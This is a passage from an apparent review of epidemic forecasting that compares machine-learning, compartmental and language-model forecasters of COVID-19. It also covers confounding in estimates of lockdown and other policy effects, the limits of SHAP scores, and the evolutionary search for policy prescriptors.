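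When trained only on data from Cyprus, both learned models did worse in two of the three periods than a forecast that repeated last week's average. When trained on data from many European countries, they beat every baseline in all three periods. This supports the decision by Miikkulainen's team to train one network on many countries. The improvement over the best simple method was modest, between 3 and 7 percentage points, and the forecasts reached only a week ahead.

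*Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, covers longer horizons. It compared XGBoost with ARIMAX, a version of ARIMA that can use additional inputs, on Cypriot data from October 2020 to December 2022. ARIMAX was more accurate on average, even though it used only infection data in this comparison, while XGBoost received weather data, hospital data and the Oxford stringency index. In the first test period, ARIMAX's error was 19 percent over 7 days and 32 percent over 21 days, compared with 23 and 48 percent for XGBoost.

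XGBoost was more accurate than ARIMAX in some waves. In the third test period, its 21-day error during the wave was 27 percent, compared with 44 percent for ARIMAX. ARIMAX assumes that a series keeps roughly the same average and variability, which is reasonable in quiet months but not in an outbreak. During waves in the first period, ARIMAX had the lower percentage error for single days, while XGBoost had the lower error for three-week totals. A health service that mainly needs warning of surges could therefore prefer XGBoost despite its worse overall score.

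Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure against a simple baseline in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*. A physics-informed neural network is trained with a penalty for departing from a set of equations, here those of an SEIRD model with 16 age groups. The team compared it with a conventional simulation of the same model, in which people move between compartments at random. Each week, both methods estimated R_0 from the data so far and forecast the next one to four weeks. Neither used policy or mobility data, because the team wanted the simplest possible comparison.

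The table shows each method's average error divided by the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. A method with a ratio above 1 is less accurate than the baseline.

| Data | Physics-informed network | Mechanistic simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated infections, R_0 of 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Simulated infections, R_0 of 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Deaths in London, first wave | 2.53 | 3.58 |

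Both methods were far better than the baseline on simulated epidemics, and the mechanistic simulation was the more accurate of the two. But the team had generated these epidemics with a constant R_0 and the same kind of equations as the models, so the models' assumptions were correct by design. On real deaths in London from March to July 2020, both methods did much worse than the baseline. While deaths were rising and around the peak, their one-week forecasts were about twice the actual number, and their three- and four-week forecasts were four to seven times the actual number.

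The team restricted R_0 to values between 1.3 and 3, so neither method could represent a lockdown that pushed it below 1. Even with an R_0 of 1.3, an SEIR epidemic in a well-mixed population starts to decline only when 23 percent of people are immune. The London result therefore shows what happens when a model can't represent a change in policy or behaviour. It isn't a fair measure of compartmental models that let transmission change.

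The two methods also differed in the accuracy of their uncertainty ranges. On simulated data, the mechanistic simulation's 90 percent ranges contained every observation, so they were wider than necessary, while the network's contained only 32 to 55 percent. In London, both methods' ranges contained fewer than half of the observed values, while the baseline's contained 79 percent.

### Does knowing the policy improve a forecast?

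The most direct evidence comes from comparing forecasts made with and without policy data. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *EpiWorld*, which presents a system for testing epidemic policies. The system's core is a neural network that predicts the next week's hospital admissions, cases and deaths in each US state from recent data, links between states and the policies in force. Like the NPI-LSTM, it feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead, in this case 12 weeks.

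The table compares this study with the others. Its last column shows whether the models' inputs included the policies in force during the forecast weeks.

| Study | Target | Horizon | Compared with | Result | Future policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miikkulainen and colleagues | Cases, 20 countries | 14 days | Linear regression | Error of 42% against 64% | Not stated |
| Lozano and colleagues | Cases, 236 regions | 3 weeks and 180 days | XPRIZE standard predictor | Error 20% and 14% lower | Yes |
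| Zehtabian and colleagues | Cases, worldwide | 4 to 5 months | NPI-LSTM and simpler LSTM | Transformer best, but accuracy very low | Yes |
| Sundar and colleagues | Deaths, US | 1 to 4 weeks | Other hub models | Learned models better at first, mechanistic ones later | Not in MIT-LCP |
| Gibson and colleagues | Hospital admissions, US | 1 to 4 weeks | Same methods without depletion | Error 8–13% lower | No |
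| Komodromos and colleagues (2025) | Cases, Cyprus | 7 to 21 days | ARIMAX | XGBoost worse on average, better in some waves | No; stringency index as an input |
| Komodromos and colleagues (2026) | Cases, Cyprus | 7 days | Simple rules and ARIMA | Better if trained on many countries | No |
| Rama and colleagues | Deaths, London | 1 to 4 weeks | Last observed value | Error 2.5 and 3.6 times as high | No |
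| Memon and colleagues | Admissions, cases and deaths, US states | 12 weeks | Five other models | Policy data lowered errors | In some versions |

Memon and colleagues trained EpiWorld on data from December 2020 to September 2021, when the Alpha and Delta variants caused the main waves. They tested it on the Omicron wave of January 2022 and the eight weeks after it. For comparison, they rebuilt five existing models. The compartmental model MechBayes and the neural networks PAN-cODE and EARTH each had one version with policy data and one without. The versions with policy data received data on how strict policy was in every week of the forecast.

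The errors in the next table are on a logarithmic scale. For rates well above 1 per 100,000 people, an error of 0.22 means a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.25, and an error of 0.93 means it was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

| Model | Average error without policy | Average error with policy | Error at the peak without policy | Error at the peak with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
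| MechBayes | 0.930 | 0.590 | 0.980 | 0.630 |
| PAN-cODE | 0.903 | 0.806 | 0.912 | 0.848 |
| EARTH | 0.271 | 0.224 | 0.468 | 0.451 |
| epidemia, pretrained | – | 0.280 | – | 0.310 |
| EpiWorld | – | 0.237 | – | 0.414 |

All three models improved when they were given policy data. MechBayes improved most, but part of its improvement may come from a steadier baseline transmission rate. The version without policy data lets the transmission rate drift during the first three weeks and then holds it fixed. The version with policy data keeps the baseline rate constant and sets the effect of the strictest policy at a 70 percent cut in transmission, which matches the team's simulator. The improvement is easier to attribute to policy data in the two neural networks. Their average error fell by 11 and 17 percent, but their error at the peak fell by only 7 and 4 percent.

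Memon and colleagues state that EpiWorld had the lowest error at the peak on all three of their datasets, two of which were simulated. Their results for the third, the real Omicron wave, contradict this. The lowest error there, 0.310, came from a pretrained version of epidemia, a semi-mechanistic model of the kind that Bhatt and colleagues developed. This version used policy data, with a single policy effect that the team estimated from the training data. The second-best result came from EARTH, a neural network that also used policy data and had a lower average error than EpiWorld.

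A model's accuracy in familiar conditions was a poor guide to its accuracy in the Omicron wave. The team's simplified version of the model by Qian and colleagues had the lowest average error (0.178) on real US data resembling the training data, but the highest (1.068) in the Omicron wave. These results may understate the older models' accuracy, because each had only three weeks of data to adjust to a new epidemic, and the team had simplified some of them to make that possible. EpiWorld's 95 percent uncertainty ranges were too narrow, containing only about 68 percent of outcomes.

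The results from Cyprus are more mixed. When Komodromos and colleagues removed the stringency index from XGBoost in their 2025 study, the model's average error over seven days rose from 24.9 to 29.0 percent in the first test period but fell slightly, from 26.1 to 25.7 percent, in the second. In the third period, the index never changed, so it could not improve the forecasts. The team had already dropped the individual NPIs because they stayed at the same level for so long that the model made little use of them.

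## Why do long forecasts fail when policy changes?

Long forecasts fail for four reasons. Forecasters working in real time don't know which policies governments will adopt, a new policy can be unlike anything in the data, people can respond differently to a rule they have lived under before, and the virus and people's immunity to it can change. Because errors compound over months, any one of these can ruin a forecast. Zehtabian and colleagues removed the first problem by giving their models the policies that governments later adopted, but forecasts of four or five months were still poor.

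### Governments react to the epidemic

In one projection, Miikkulainen and colleagues kept the NPIs of 18 April 2020 fixed for 180 days. This is a legitimate scenario but a poor prediction, because governments usually tighten restrictions when cases rise and loosen them when cases fall.

Suppose a country has 1,000 new cases a day, growing by 3 percent a day. If policy doesn't change, it will have about 5,900 a day after 60 days. But suppose the government imposes restrictions when cases pass 2,000 a day, on day 24, and cases then fall by 2 percent a day. On day 60 there will be just under 1,000 new cases. A forecast that assumed no policy change would be six times too high, even though it had the right growth rate for the original policy.

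People also react to an epidemic without government orders. *On the effectiveness of COVID-19 restrictions and lockdowns* notes that consumers changed their shopping habits mostly by choice. It also notes that in models with such reactions, the reproduction number tends towards 1, sometimes with oscillations if people react late. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* says these reactions probably explain why many compartmental models overestimated the epidemic, some within four weeks.

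Few forecasters built policy reactions to the pandemic into their models. According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one model used to forecast COVID-19 deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic worsened. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan also found only one when they reviewed the US Forecast Hub for *Enhancing long-term forecasting*. This was the IHME model, which assumed that mandates would be reimposed when the death rate reached a threshold.

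To test how much this matters, they built SEIRb, an SEIR model with the transmission rate

β = β_0 × w / (1 + α × f)^γ

Here β_0 is the rate without caution, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the perceived death rate, which lags behind the actual rate. The parameters α and γ set how strongly people and governments respond. Suppose R_t would be 2.5 without caution, γ is 1, and α is 0.5 with f measured in deaths per million a day. At 1 death per million, R_t is 2.5/1.5, or 1.67, and the epidemic grows. At 8 deaths per million, R_t is 0.5 and the epidemic shrinks. R_t is 1 at 3 deaths per million, so the epidemic keeps returning towards that level, often overshooting it because of the lag. The model can therefore produce repeated waves without any change in the virus.

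The team forecast deaths in US states up to 20 weeks ahead from 46 dates between May 2020 and March 2021. SEIRb was more accurate than the hub's median forecast. Without the reaction to deaths, the model was much less accurate than that median. The team built SEIRb with hindsight, and the test ended before the Delta variant spread in the United States.

The tendency of R_t to move towards 1 also explains why a forecast that repeats the latest number of deaths is hard to beat. The best models in Rahmandad and colleagues' comparison beat it at every horizon, but their advantage stopped growing after 12 weeks.

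SEIRb combines the reactions of governments and individuals in one formula, with no separate input for policy, so a government can't use it to compare two policy schedules. The NPI-LSTM requires a policy schedule as input and can't predict one. Miikkulainen's team connected it to prescriptors, programs that choose each day's NPIs from the previous 21 case ratios, but designed them to find good policies rather than to predict what governments would do.

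Governments also react to forecasts. England planned to remove its last legal limits on social contact on 21 June 2021. That month, *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* projected a large third wave if this went ahead and a much smaller one after a month's delay. The government waited until 19 July, so nobody can check the first projection against what happened. An unconditional forecast of a large wave could have prompted the same delay, which could then have made the forecast wrong.

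It is hard to show that any one projection changed a decision. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) describes how three universities' projections passed through two expert committees before reaching ministers, who also weighed social and economic factors. In *Models for SARS-CoV-2 health policies*, one team tried to measure the influence of its own projections. The national stringency index was 57.87 when the weekly average passed 50,000 cases a day in the second wave, and 72.69 at the same point in the third. Projections may have contributed to the stricter response, but so could experience from the second wave.

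### Policies without precedent

A model faces distribution shift when the inputs it receives in use differ from those in its training data. By mid-May 2020, many countries had imposed restrictions but few had lifted most of them. Most of the days with almost no NPIs in the training data came from the start of an outbreak, before people had changed their habits. To forecast a reopening in June, the NPI-LSTM therefore had to rely on how the virus had spread under few restrictions in February and March.

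RIO's ranges were much wider for such schedules, and Miikkulainen and colleagues told readers to treat those forecasts as indicative only. They also took the wide ranges as a sign that lifting nearly all restrictions would leave a country vulnerable to further waves. That conclusion was reasonable, but the wide ranges are weak evidence for it because RIO would have produced them for any unfamiliar policy, even a harmless one.

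The start of an outbreak can be just as unlike the training data. Italy recorded between zero and three cases a day until 22 February 2020, when it recorded 17. If there had been one case a day in the previous week, the weekly average would have jumped from 1 to about 3.3, a ratio well above the training cap of 2. Forecasts from around 1 March were inaccurate, and the team suggested that much of the early spread came from unpredictable events such as a church gathering or a football match.

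A compartmental modeller has to assume a transmission rate for an untried policy. When Keeling and colleagues at the University of Warwick modelled England's reopening in early 2021, they had to guess how far people would return to normal at each step, and they overestimated this in their second report, from March. Because the guess is explicit in a compartmental model, the modeller can show results for several values. A neural network also extrapolates, but without an explicit assumption that the modeller can vary. This helps explain why the purely data-driven network did so badly in the SL-BiLEM team's lockdown test.

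### The same rule with a different effect

A rule can lose much of its effect without any change in the policy record. Suppose R_0 is 3 and a lockdown would remove 80 percent of transmission if everyone complied. If 90 percent comply, the lockdown removes 72 percent of transmission, R_t is 0.84, and the epidemic shrinks. If compliance then falls to 70 percent, the lockdown removes only 56 percent, R_t rises to 1.32, and the epidemic grows.

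The NPI-LSTM retrospectively forecast far too few cases for Italy in March 2020, perhaps because the same NPI levels stood for different behaviour in the training data and in Italy at the time. Miikkulainen and colleagues point out that the training data came from 20 countries at a later stage of the pandemic, when people may have followed the rules more carefully. The model would then have learned a lockdown effect that was too strong for Italy in March. The coding of Italy's regional lockdown could also have caused the mismatch.

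A longer record comes from England, where Keeling and colleagues fitted their model to the epidemic to estimate "precautionary behaviour", meaning everything people did that lowered transmission, whether or not the law required it. It rose with each lockdown and declined gradually between them. The legal limits stayed the same from 17 May to 19 July 2021, but precautionary behaviour rose in June as people worried about the Delta variant, fell sharply during the European football championship, and rose again when a contact-tracing app told large numbers of people to isolate. The team writes that its early reports "naively assumed" that behaviour would follow the legal restrictions.

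A study of Ghana also suggests that the link between rules and transmission weakened. *Association between mobility, non-pharmaceutical interventions, and COVID-19 transmission in Ghana* describes a regression of R_t on NPI strictness and mobility, fitted to 173 different periods. Strictness and R_t were most closely associated early in the epidemic. Even in the period with the best fit, from 12 March to 12 May, the model's inputs accounted for only about half of the variation in R_t.

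Both kinds of model make this error if they give each NPI a fixed effect. A compartmental modeller can at least add a decline in compliance as a scenario, whereas the NPI-LSTM can respond to a decline only after it shows up in case numbers.

### A changing virus

Keeling and colleagues estimate that the Delta variant raised the reproduction number in England by 67 percent. A policy that had kept R_t at 0.9 would then allow an R_t of 1.5.

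A compartmental modeller can raise the transmission rate as soon as evidence from another country shows that a new variant spreads faster, or to simulate a hypothetical variant. The modeller can also move people out of the susceptible compartment as they are vaccinated and back into it as their immunity wanes. The NPI-LSTM can't account for a variant or vaccine until it has changed the case ratios. Even then, the effect soon fades in a long rollout, because the predicted ratio tends to settle at a value set by the policy. If the network learned that value before Delta, its forecast will drift back towards the growth rate of the older virus. Retraining helps only once there are enough data on the new variant.

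Assumptions about a virus can also be wrong, even when the forecast matches the data. Hospital admissions in England in the second half of 2021 fell well within the wide 95 percent ranges that the Warwick team had projected in February. Yet the projections left out Delta and assumed faster vaccination than actually occurred, which lowered them. They also assumed too little caution after restrictions ended and too little protection from vaccines, which raised them. In February, for example, the team's central assumption was that one dose cut the risk of hospital admission by 70 percent, and the team raised this to 80 percent in its next report. The errors largely offset one another for hospital admissions, but the model still overestimated deaths, possibly because treatment had improved.

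### How long assumptions hold

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offers a large record of how quickly assumptions go out of date. Its organisers usually defined four scenarios per round by combining two values for each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022.

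Researchers evaluating the hub first checked whether the true value of each factor fell between the two values assumed in the scenarios. For example, if the scenarios assumed vaccine coverage of 70 and 80 percent, actual coverage of 75 percent counted as a success. They could check 19 of the 28 factors, and 14 were successes. They lacked the data to check the NPI assumptions from three early rounds, so the evaluation doesn't show how well the hub anticipated policy.

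In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, after 22 weeks on average (median 16). Users had less time than that, because projections were published an average of five weeks after the scenarios were final. The organisers cancelled another round before release because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

Howerton and colleagues scored only the scenarios closest to reality, and only until an unanticipated variant became dominant, to separate errors due to bad assumptions from errors due to bad models. The table shows the results for the hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' projections. The error is a standard score that penalises both missing the outcome and giving too wide a range.

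| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes within the ensemble's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes within a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error compared with assuming no change | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Ensemble's error compared with four-week forecasts | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

When their assumptions were roughly correct, projections for months ahead were clearly better than assuming no change. They were worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. Those forecasts had the advantage of much more recent data, but the projections benefited because the team chose the most realistic scenarios afterwards.

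The ensemble predicted turning points poorly. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It identified only 24 percent of increases, which are when governments most need a warning.

Two rounds assumed the right range for Delta's transmissibility, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues attribute this partly to vaccine protection that waned faster than expected and to changes in people's behaviour after a quiet early summer. The two rounds on the first Omicron wave did much better, and their projections of cases and hospital admissions were more accurate than the four-week forecasts. The teams had early data from South Africa, and behaviour was fairly stable. Omicron also infected many people who had some immunity, so differences in immunity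 between places mattered less.

Some projections did well by luck. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the best score came from a scenario that the team had not judged closest to reality.

### Updating the model as data arrive

The simplest remedy is to refit the model regularly and make a new forecast. *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* illustrates this with a Dutch model that uses data on travel between regions. The model forecast the number of infections accurately only during longer periods without changes in mobility restrictions. Its accuracy dropped in the first week after a change and recovered the following week, mainly because data on the most recently infected people were missing at first. A forecaster who updates every week therefore has only a short period of poor forecasts after each policy change, while a six-month forecast made before the change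 is not corrected.

Rahmandad and colleagues tested a related step, resetting the numbers of exposed and infectious people to match recent data just before each forecast. This improved SEIRb's forecasts noticeably at short horizons but not beyond eight weeks. Resetting corrects the forecast's starting point, but after eight weeks the outcome depends mostly on how transmission has changed since the forecast was made.

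Data on behaviour can reveal a change sooner than case counts. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes a mechanistic model of the Austin area in Texas that estimates transmission from mobility data. Around surges, it combined accuracy with narrow forecast ranges better than three simpler models, and removing the mobility data made its forecasts much more uncertain. However, future mobility is as unknown as future policy when forecasting months ahead.

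Researchers can also keep training a learned model as new data arrive, which is called online or incremental learning. *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases* (Stylianides, Malialis and Kolios, 2023) tested this on forecasts 1, 7 and 14 days ahead and reports accurate predictions during outbreaks. The outcome of each forecast was known within two weeks and could then be used to update the model. A later test on US hospital data found that frequent retraining doesn't always help, even at short horizons.

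### Language models that read about policies and variants

A large language model can take a written description of a new rule or variant as input, even if the training data has no column for it. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, applied this idea by further training Meta's LLaMA 2 to create PandemicLLM. For each US state and week, the model receives a text of about 300 words. The text covers the state's population and health system, recent trends, current policies and any changes since the previous week, and health authorities' reports on current variants. A small recurrent network, similar to an LSTM, converts recent hospitalisation rates into a form the language model can use.

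PandemicLLM predicts the trend in hospitalisations one or three weeks ahead, using five categories from substantial decrease to substantial increase. Du and colleagues trained it on data from January 2021 to September 2022 and tested it on the following 16 weeks. The three sizes of the model were right 55 to 57 percent of the time one week ahead, compared with 47 percent for the best of the simpler methods. Three weeks ahead, they were right 45 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent.

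During the test, a new variant, BQ.1, became dominant. The first official report on its properties appeared on 27 October 2022, and the team added a description of the variant to the model's input that week without retraining. This reduced the error of one version's three-week forecasts by 28 percent. A learned model can therefore use evidence about a variant before its full effect appears in the hospital data, much as a compartmental modeller can.

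The test provides much less evidence about policy, partly because few US restrictions remained to change by autumn 2022. The simpler methods also received neither policy nor variant descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy text contributed. The model's input describes current policy rather than a future schedule, so the model can't compare policy schedules for the months ahead.

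Du, Zhao and colleagues later published the work in *Nature Computational Science* as *Advancing real time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025), which reports a longer test of 19 months. The review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) cites the model's performance over long periods without retraining as evidence that it is robust and adaptable.

PandemicLLM did less well in a harder test. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained it only on data up to the end of May 2021 and ran it for 81 weeks, through five periods with different dominant variants. They compared it with a version retrained every week and with their own system, EpiEvolve. EpiEvolve leaves the trained model unchanged but stores each forecast with its outcome and a short written explanation of any error. It turns recurring errors into written rules and adds relevant cases and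 rules to the input for later forecasts.

The table shows the share of correct predictions in each period. The last column shows how many weeks each method took to recover after a new variant became dominant.

| Method | Delta | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All weeks | Weeks to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, unchanged | 59% | 71% | 64% | 43% | 46% | 56% | 5 |
| PandemicLLM, retrained weekly | 59% | 70% | 63% | 46% | 49% | 57% | 5 |
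| EpiEvolve | 62% | 75% | 69% | 56% | 58% | 63% | 2 |

PandemicLLM's accuracy fell sharply when BA.5 took over, even though its input included information about variants. Weekly retraining helped slightly with the last two variants but made the model slightly worse on BA.1 and BA.2. EpiEvolve did better in every period and recovered faster. The recovery times understate EpiEvolve's advantage because Lu and colleagues measured each method's recovery against its own later accuracy, which was much lower for PandemicLLM under the last two variants.

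## Can the learned effects guide the choice of policy?

A government choosing between two policy schedules needs to know what difference its choice would make. A model can forecast well without estimating that difference correctly, as long as the rules in its data are correlated with whatever actually changes transmission. During the pandemic they usually were, a problem statisticians call confounding. Governments tightened their rules as cases rose, introduced several at once, and often acted in the same weeks that people were becoming more careful anyway.

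### How a useless measure can look effective

Suppose closing parks has no effect on infection. In each of 20 countries, R_t is 1.5 until the news becomes alarming. People then start avoiding one another, which lowers R_t to 0.8, and in the same week the government closes the parks.

| True R_t | Parks open | Parks closed |
|---|---|---|
| People not yet cautious | 1.5 (in the data) | 1.5 (never observed) |
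| People cautious | 0.8 (never observed) | 0.8 (in the data) |

A model that receives the park rules but not people's caution learns that closing parks cuts transmission by 47 percent. It will forecast correctly for a 21st country where both changes happen together. If that country's government closes the parks a month early, before anyone is worried, the model forecasts an R_t of 0.8 while the true value stays at 1.5. If the government reopens the parks while people are still cautious, the model forecasts a surge that does not happen. Data from another 100 such countries would not help, because they would also lack these two combinations. The NPI-LSTM also receives past case ratios, but these start to reflect the new caution only about two weeks later, when the parks are already closed.

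A useful measure can look harmful for a related reason. Suppose a curfew cuts transmission by 20 percent, but governments impose it only where R_t would otherwise be 1.5, and R_t is 1.0 everywhere else. Places with a curfew then have an R_t of 1.2, so in a simple comparison, curfews appear to raise transmission by 20 percent.

Comparing each country with its own past avoids this error but not the first one. *Tracking ℛ of COVID-19* compares R_t before and after five kinds of NPI in 14 European countries, and warns that such a comparison assumes R_t would have continued as before without the intervention. In the park example, that assumption fails in the week of the closure. Mobility data don't solve this problem either, because phones record that people stayed at home but not whether they did so because of an order.

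### The dispute over Europe's lockdowns

The best-known attempt to estimate the effects of NPIs came from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, because case counts depended too much on testing, and worked backwards to the infections that had caused them. In their model R_t stays constant until a government introduces a measure, then changes at once. In simplified form,

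R_t = R_0 × e^(−(a_1 × I_1 + a_2 × I_2 + … + a_5 × I_5 + b × L))

Each I is 1 if its measure is in force and 0 if not. The five measures are social distancing advice, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and lockdown. The effects a_1 to a_5 are the same in every country. L becomes 1 when a country introduces its last measure, and b is an adjustment that differs between countries.

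The team estimated that R_t fell by 82 percent, from an average of 3.8 to 0.66. They attributed nearly all of the drop to lockdown, which they estimated reduced R_t by 81 percent (75 to 87). Lockdown alone would bring an R_0 of 3.8 down to about 0.72. Governments had introduced the other measures so close together, all in March, that the team could not separate their effects.

Critics reran the published code and concentrated on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Deaths fell there too, so something must have pushed R_t below 1. In the fitted model, Sweden's ban on public events did this by reducing R_t by 71 percent, while the same kind of ban reduced it by an average of less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. The adjustment b allowed this difference because the ban counted as Sweden's last measure. When the critics made a different measure the last one,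 the large effect moved to that measure. The order depended partly on how the ban was defined, since Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count. The critics concluded that the model tends to assign most of the fall in R_t to the last measure, which in most countries was the lockdown.

*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* explains how this could happen. Before lockdown, measures followed one another so quickly that the deaths could not determine the size of each step, so the result depended on the model's prior, the assumption it starts from. That prior favours a few large changes in R_t over several small ones. The difference matters a great deal. One cut of 82 percent takes R_t from 3.8 to 0.7, but so do five successive cuts of 29 percent:

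3.8 → 2.7 → 1.9 → 1.4 → 0.98 → 0.7

In the second version, R_t is already just below 1 before the fifth measure, the lockdown. The study's reconstruction for Britain appears to contradict Flaxman's team, which estimated that infections rose until the eve of lockdown.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) published a reply to the critics in the same volume of *Nature*. In their original paper, they had already let lockdown have an entirely separate effect in each country, and the effects remained large everywhere. This makes it unlikely that a few countries with many deaths produced the result elsewhere, but it doesn't answer the objection about order, because lockdown still came last in most countries. Researchers who compared the robustness of several such models also found their model highly sensitive to its assumptions, but noted that its creators had not claimed to distinguish the effects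 of individual NPIs.

Estimates made without policy data give the lockdown account some support. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found from case counts that the reproduction number was significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. It was below 1 in Denmark and Germany, though both had unusual early outbreaks. In Austria and Switzerland, it fell below 1 so soon after lockdown that smoothing could have hidden an earlier fall. So in most countries the epidemic was still growing when lockdown began. This is compatible with a large effect of lockdown, but also with the possibility that earlier measures and caution had already brought R_t from 3.8 to 1.2 and lockdown caused only the small remaining drop.

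Another study, quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), reached a much less favourable result. It compared eight countries that had mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures with Sweden and South Korea, which had neither. NPIs overall were associated with significantly slower case growth in nine of the ten countries. After subtracting the effect of the milder measures, the researchers found no clear additional benefit from the stricter ones in any country. This doesn't show that the stricter measures had no benefit, and the comparison assumes that without them the eight countries would have followed Sweden's or South Korea's course. Sweden also doesn't show what happens when a country takes no action. *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (Mishra, Scott and colleagues, 2021) singles it out for relying on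 voluntary measures.

Both sides of the Flaxman dispute accepted that the measures had together reduced transmission. How much each measure had contributed remained uncertain, and a government needs to know this when it wants to lift one measure and keep another.

Governments used the numbers despite the uncertainty. Flaxman and colleagues compared the epidemic with one in which R_t stayed at its starting value, and estimated that interventions had prevented 3.1 million deaths. They called this comparison illustrative and said that people would have changed their behaviour without orders, which makes the estimate too high, although the comparison also leaves out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, which lowers the estimate. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state relied on the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. *A comparative analysis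 of the effects of containment policies* says that such early work had an outsized influence, but that the arguments over it helped later researchers find weaknesses in data and design.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Perra (2021), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 347 articles from the first year of the pandemic and called the feedback between behaviour and disease arguably "the hard problem of epidemiology". Studies that cover more years have more to account for. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, list growing immunity, new variants and the seasons, as well as the interactions between measures. They estimated the overall effect of all the NPIs in force at each time, a more modest aim that the data can better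 support.

### What SHAP scores measure

A neural network or a set of 1,300 decision trees has no single coefficient that gives the effect of school closures. Researchers therefore often use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, to divide each prediction among the model's inputs.

Suppose a model's average prediction for the transmission rate is 0.08 a day, and it predicts 0.05 for a state with closed bars and a mask mandate. The program starts from the average and reveals the state's policies one at a time. If it reveals the bar closure first, the prediction falls by 0.02, and the mask mandate then lowers it by another 0.01. In the opposite order, each policy lowers it by 0.015. Averaging over both orders gives the bar closure a score of −0.0175 and the mask mandate a score of −0.0125, which add up to the full difference of −0.03.

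Sruthi and colleagues calculated such scores for their model of American states and found that rules on bars, restaurants and masks made some of the largest contributions. In Alabama, the mask score changed from raising the predicted transmission rate to lowering it in the week the state introduced its mandate. This shows only that the model's prediction changed when one of its inputs changed, and doesn't measure what the mandate achieved. In the park example, SHAP would give park closures a large negative score, which would describe the model correctly even though the model is wrong about parks. When two rules nearly always change together, a model may use one and ignore the other, and the scores will reflect only the one it uses.

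The team warned against reading too much causation into the scores. It also loosened one or two rules in the model by a step and called a state's policy "overdesigned" if predicted transmission hardly rose. By this test, California could have relaxed its rules in early August 2020, while Missouri was the most sensitive to relaxation. The test relies on the causal reading that the team had cautioned against, and the team presented it as a conceptual illustration.

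If models were recovering the true effects of NPIs, their rankings should roughly agree. They overlap only in part.

| Study | What it ranks | Highest-ranked measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | Estimated reduction in R_t | Lockdown |
| Sruthi and colleagues | SHAP scores in US states | Bars, restaurants, masks |
| Lozano and colleagues | Importance for the XPRIZE standard predictor's long-run ratio | Workplaces, schools, testing policy, gatherings, public transport |
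| Janko and colleagues | Regression coefficients | Public events, schools, contact tracing, international travel |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies used different inputs. Sruthi's team left out schools, and Flaxman's team had no separate category for restaurants. But Lozano's and Janko's teams both used the twelve XPRIZE indicators, and workplace closing still ranked first in one study and much lower in the other. Janko's team was surprised by how high contact tracing ranked, which is hard to do well and which other studies rate lower.

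SHAP scores and similar rankings are still useful for finding faults in a model. If a measure hardly ever changed but has a large score, as with the public information campaigns in the Ljubljana regression, something has gone wrong.

### Evolving a policy

Miikkulainen and colleagues built the NPI-LSTM mainly to search for good policies. A computer can use it to test millions of schedules, including ones nobody would have proposed, whereas a person can only think of a few and run a forecast for each.

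The search produces prescriptors. Each is a small neural network that receives the last 21 case ratios and chooses a level for each of the eight NPIs. It has 968 adjustable numbers, and nobody can train them in the usual way because there are no examples of correct policies to copy. The team instead used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Create 250 prescriptors with random weights.
2. Let each one choose the NPIs for a day, ask the NPI-LSTM for the resulting case ratio, give that ratio back to the prescriptor, and continue for 180 days in each of 20 countries.
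3. Record two averages, predicted daily cases and the strictness of the chosen policy (the sum of the eight levels, at most 23).
4. Keep the best 6 percent, and fill the other places by mixing the weights of pairs of good prescriptors and changing some of them slightly at random.
5. Repeat for 110 generations.

The whole search took about 72 hours on one computer and required up to 99 million one-day predictions.

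No single prescriptor is best, because reducing cases usually requires stricter rules. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both cases and strictness and better on one of them. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and a government can choose among them according to how much strictness it will accept.

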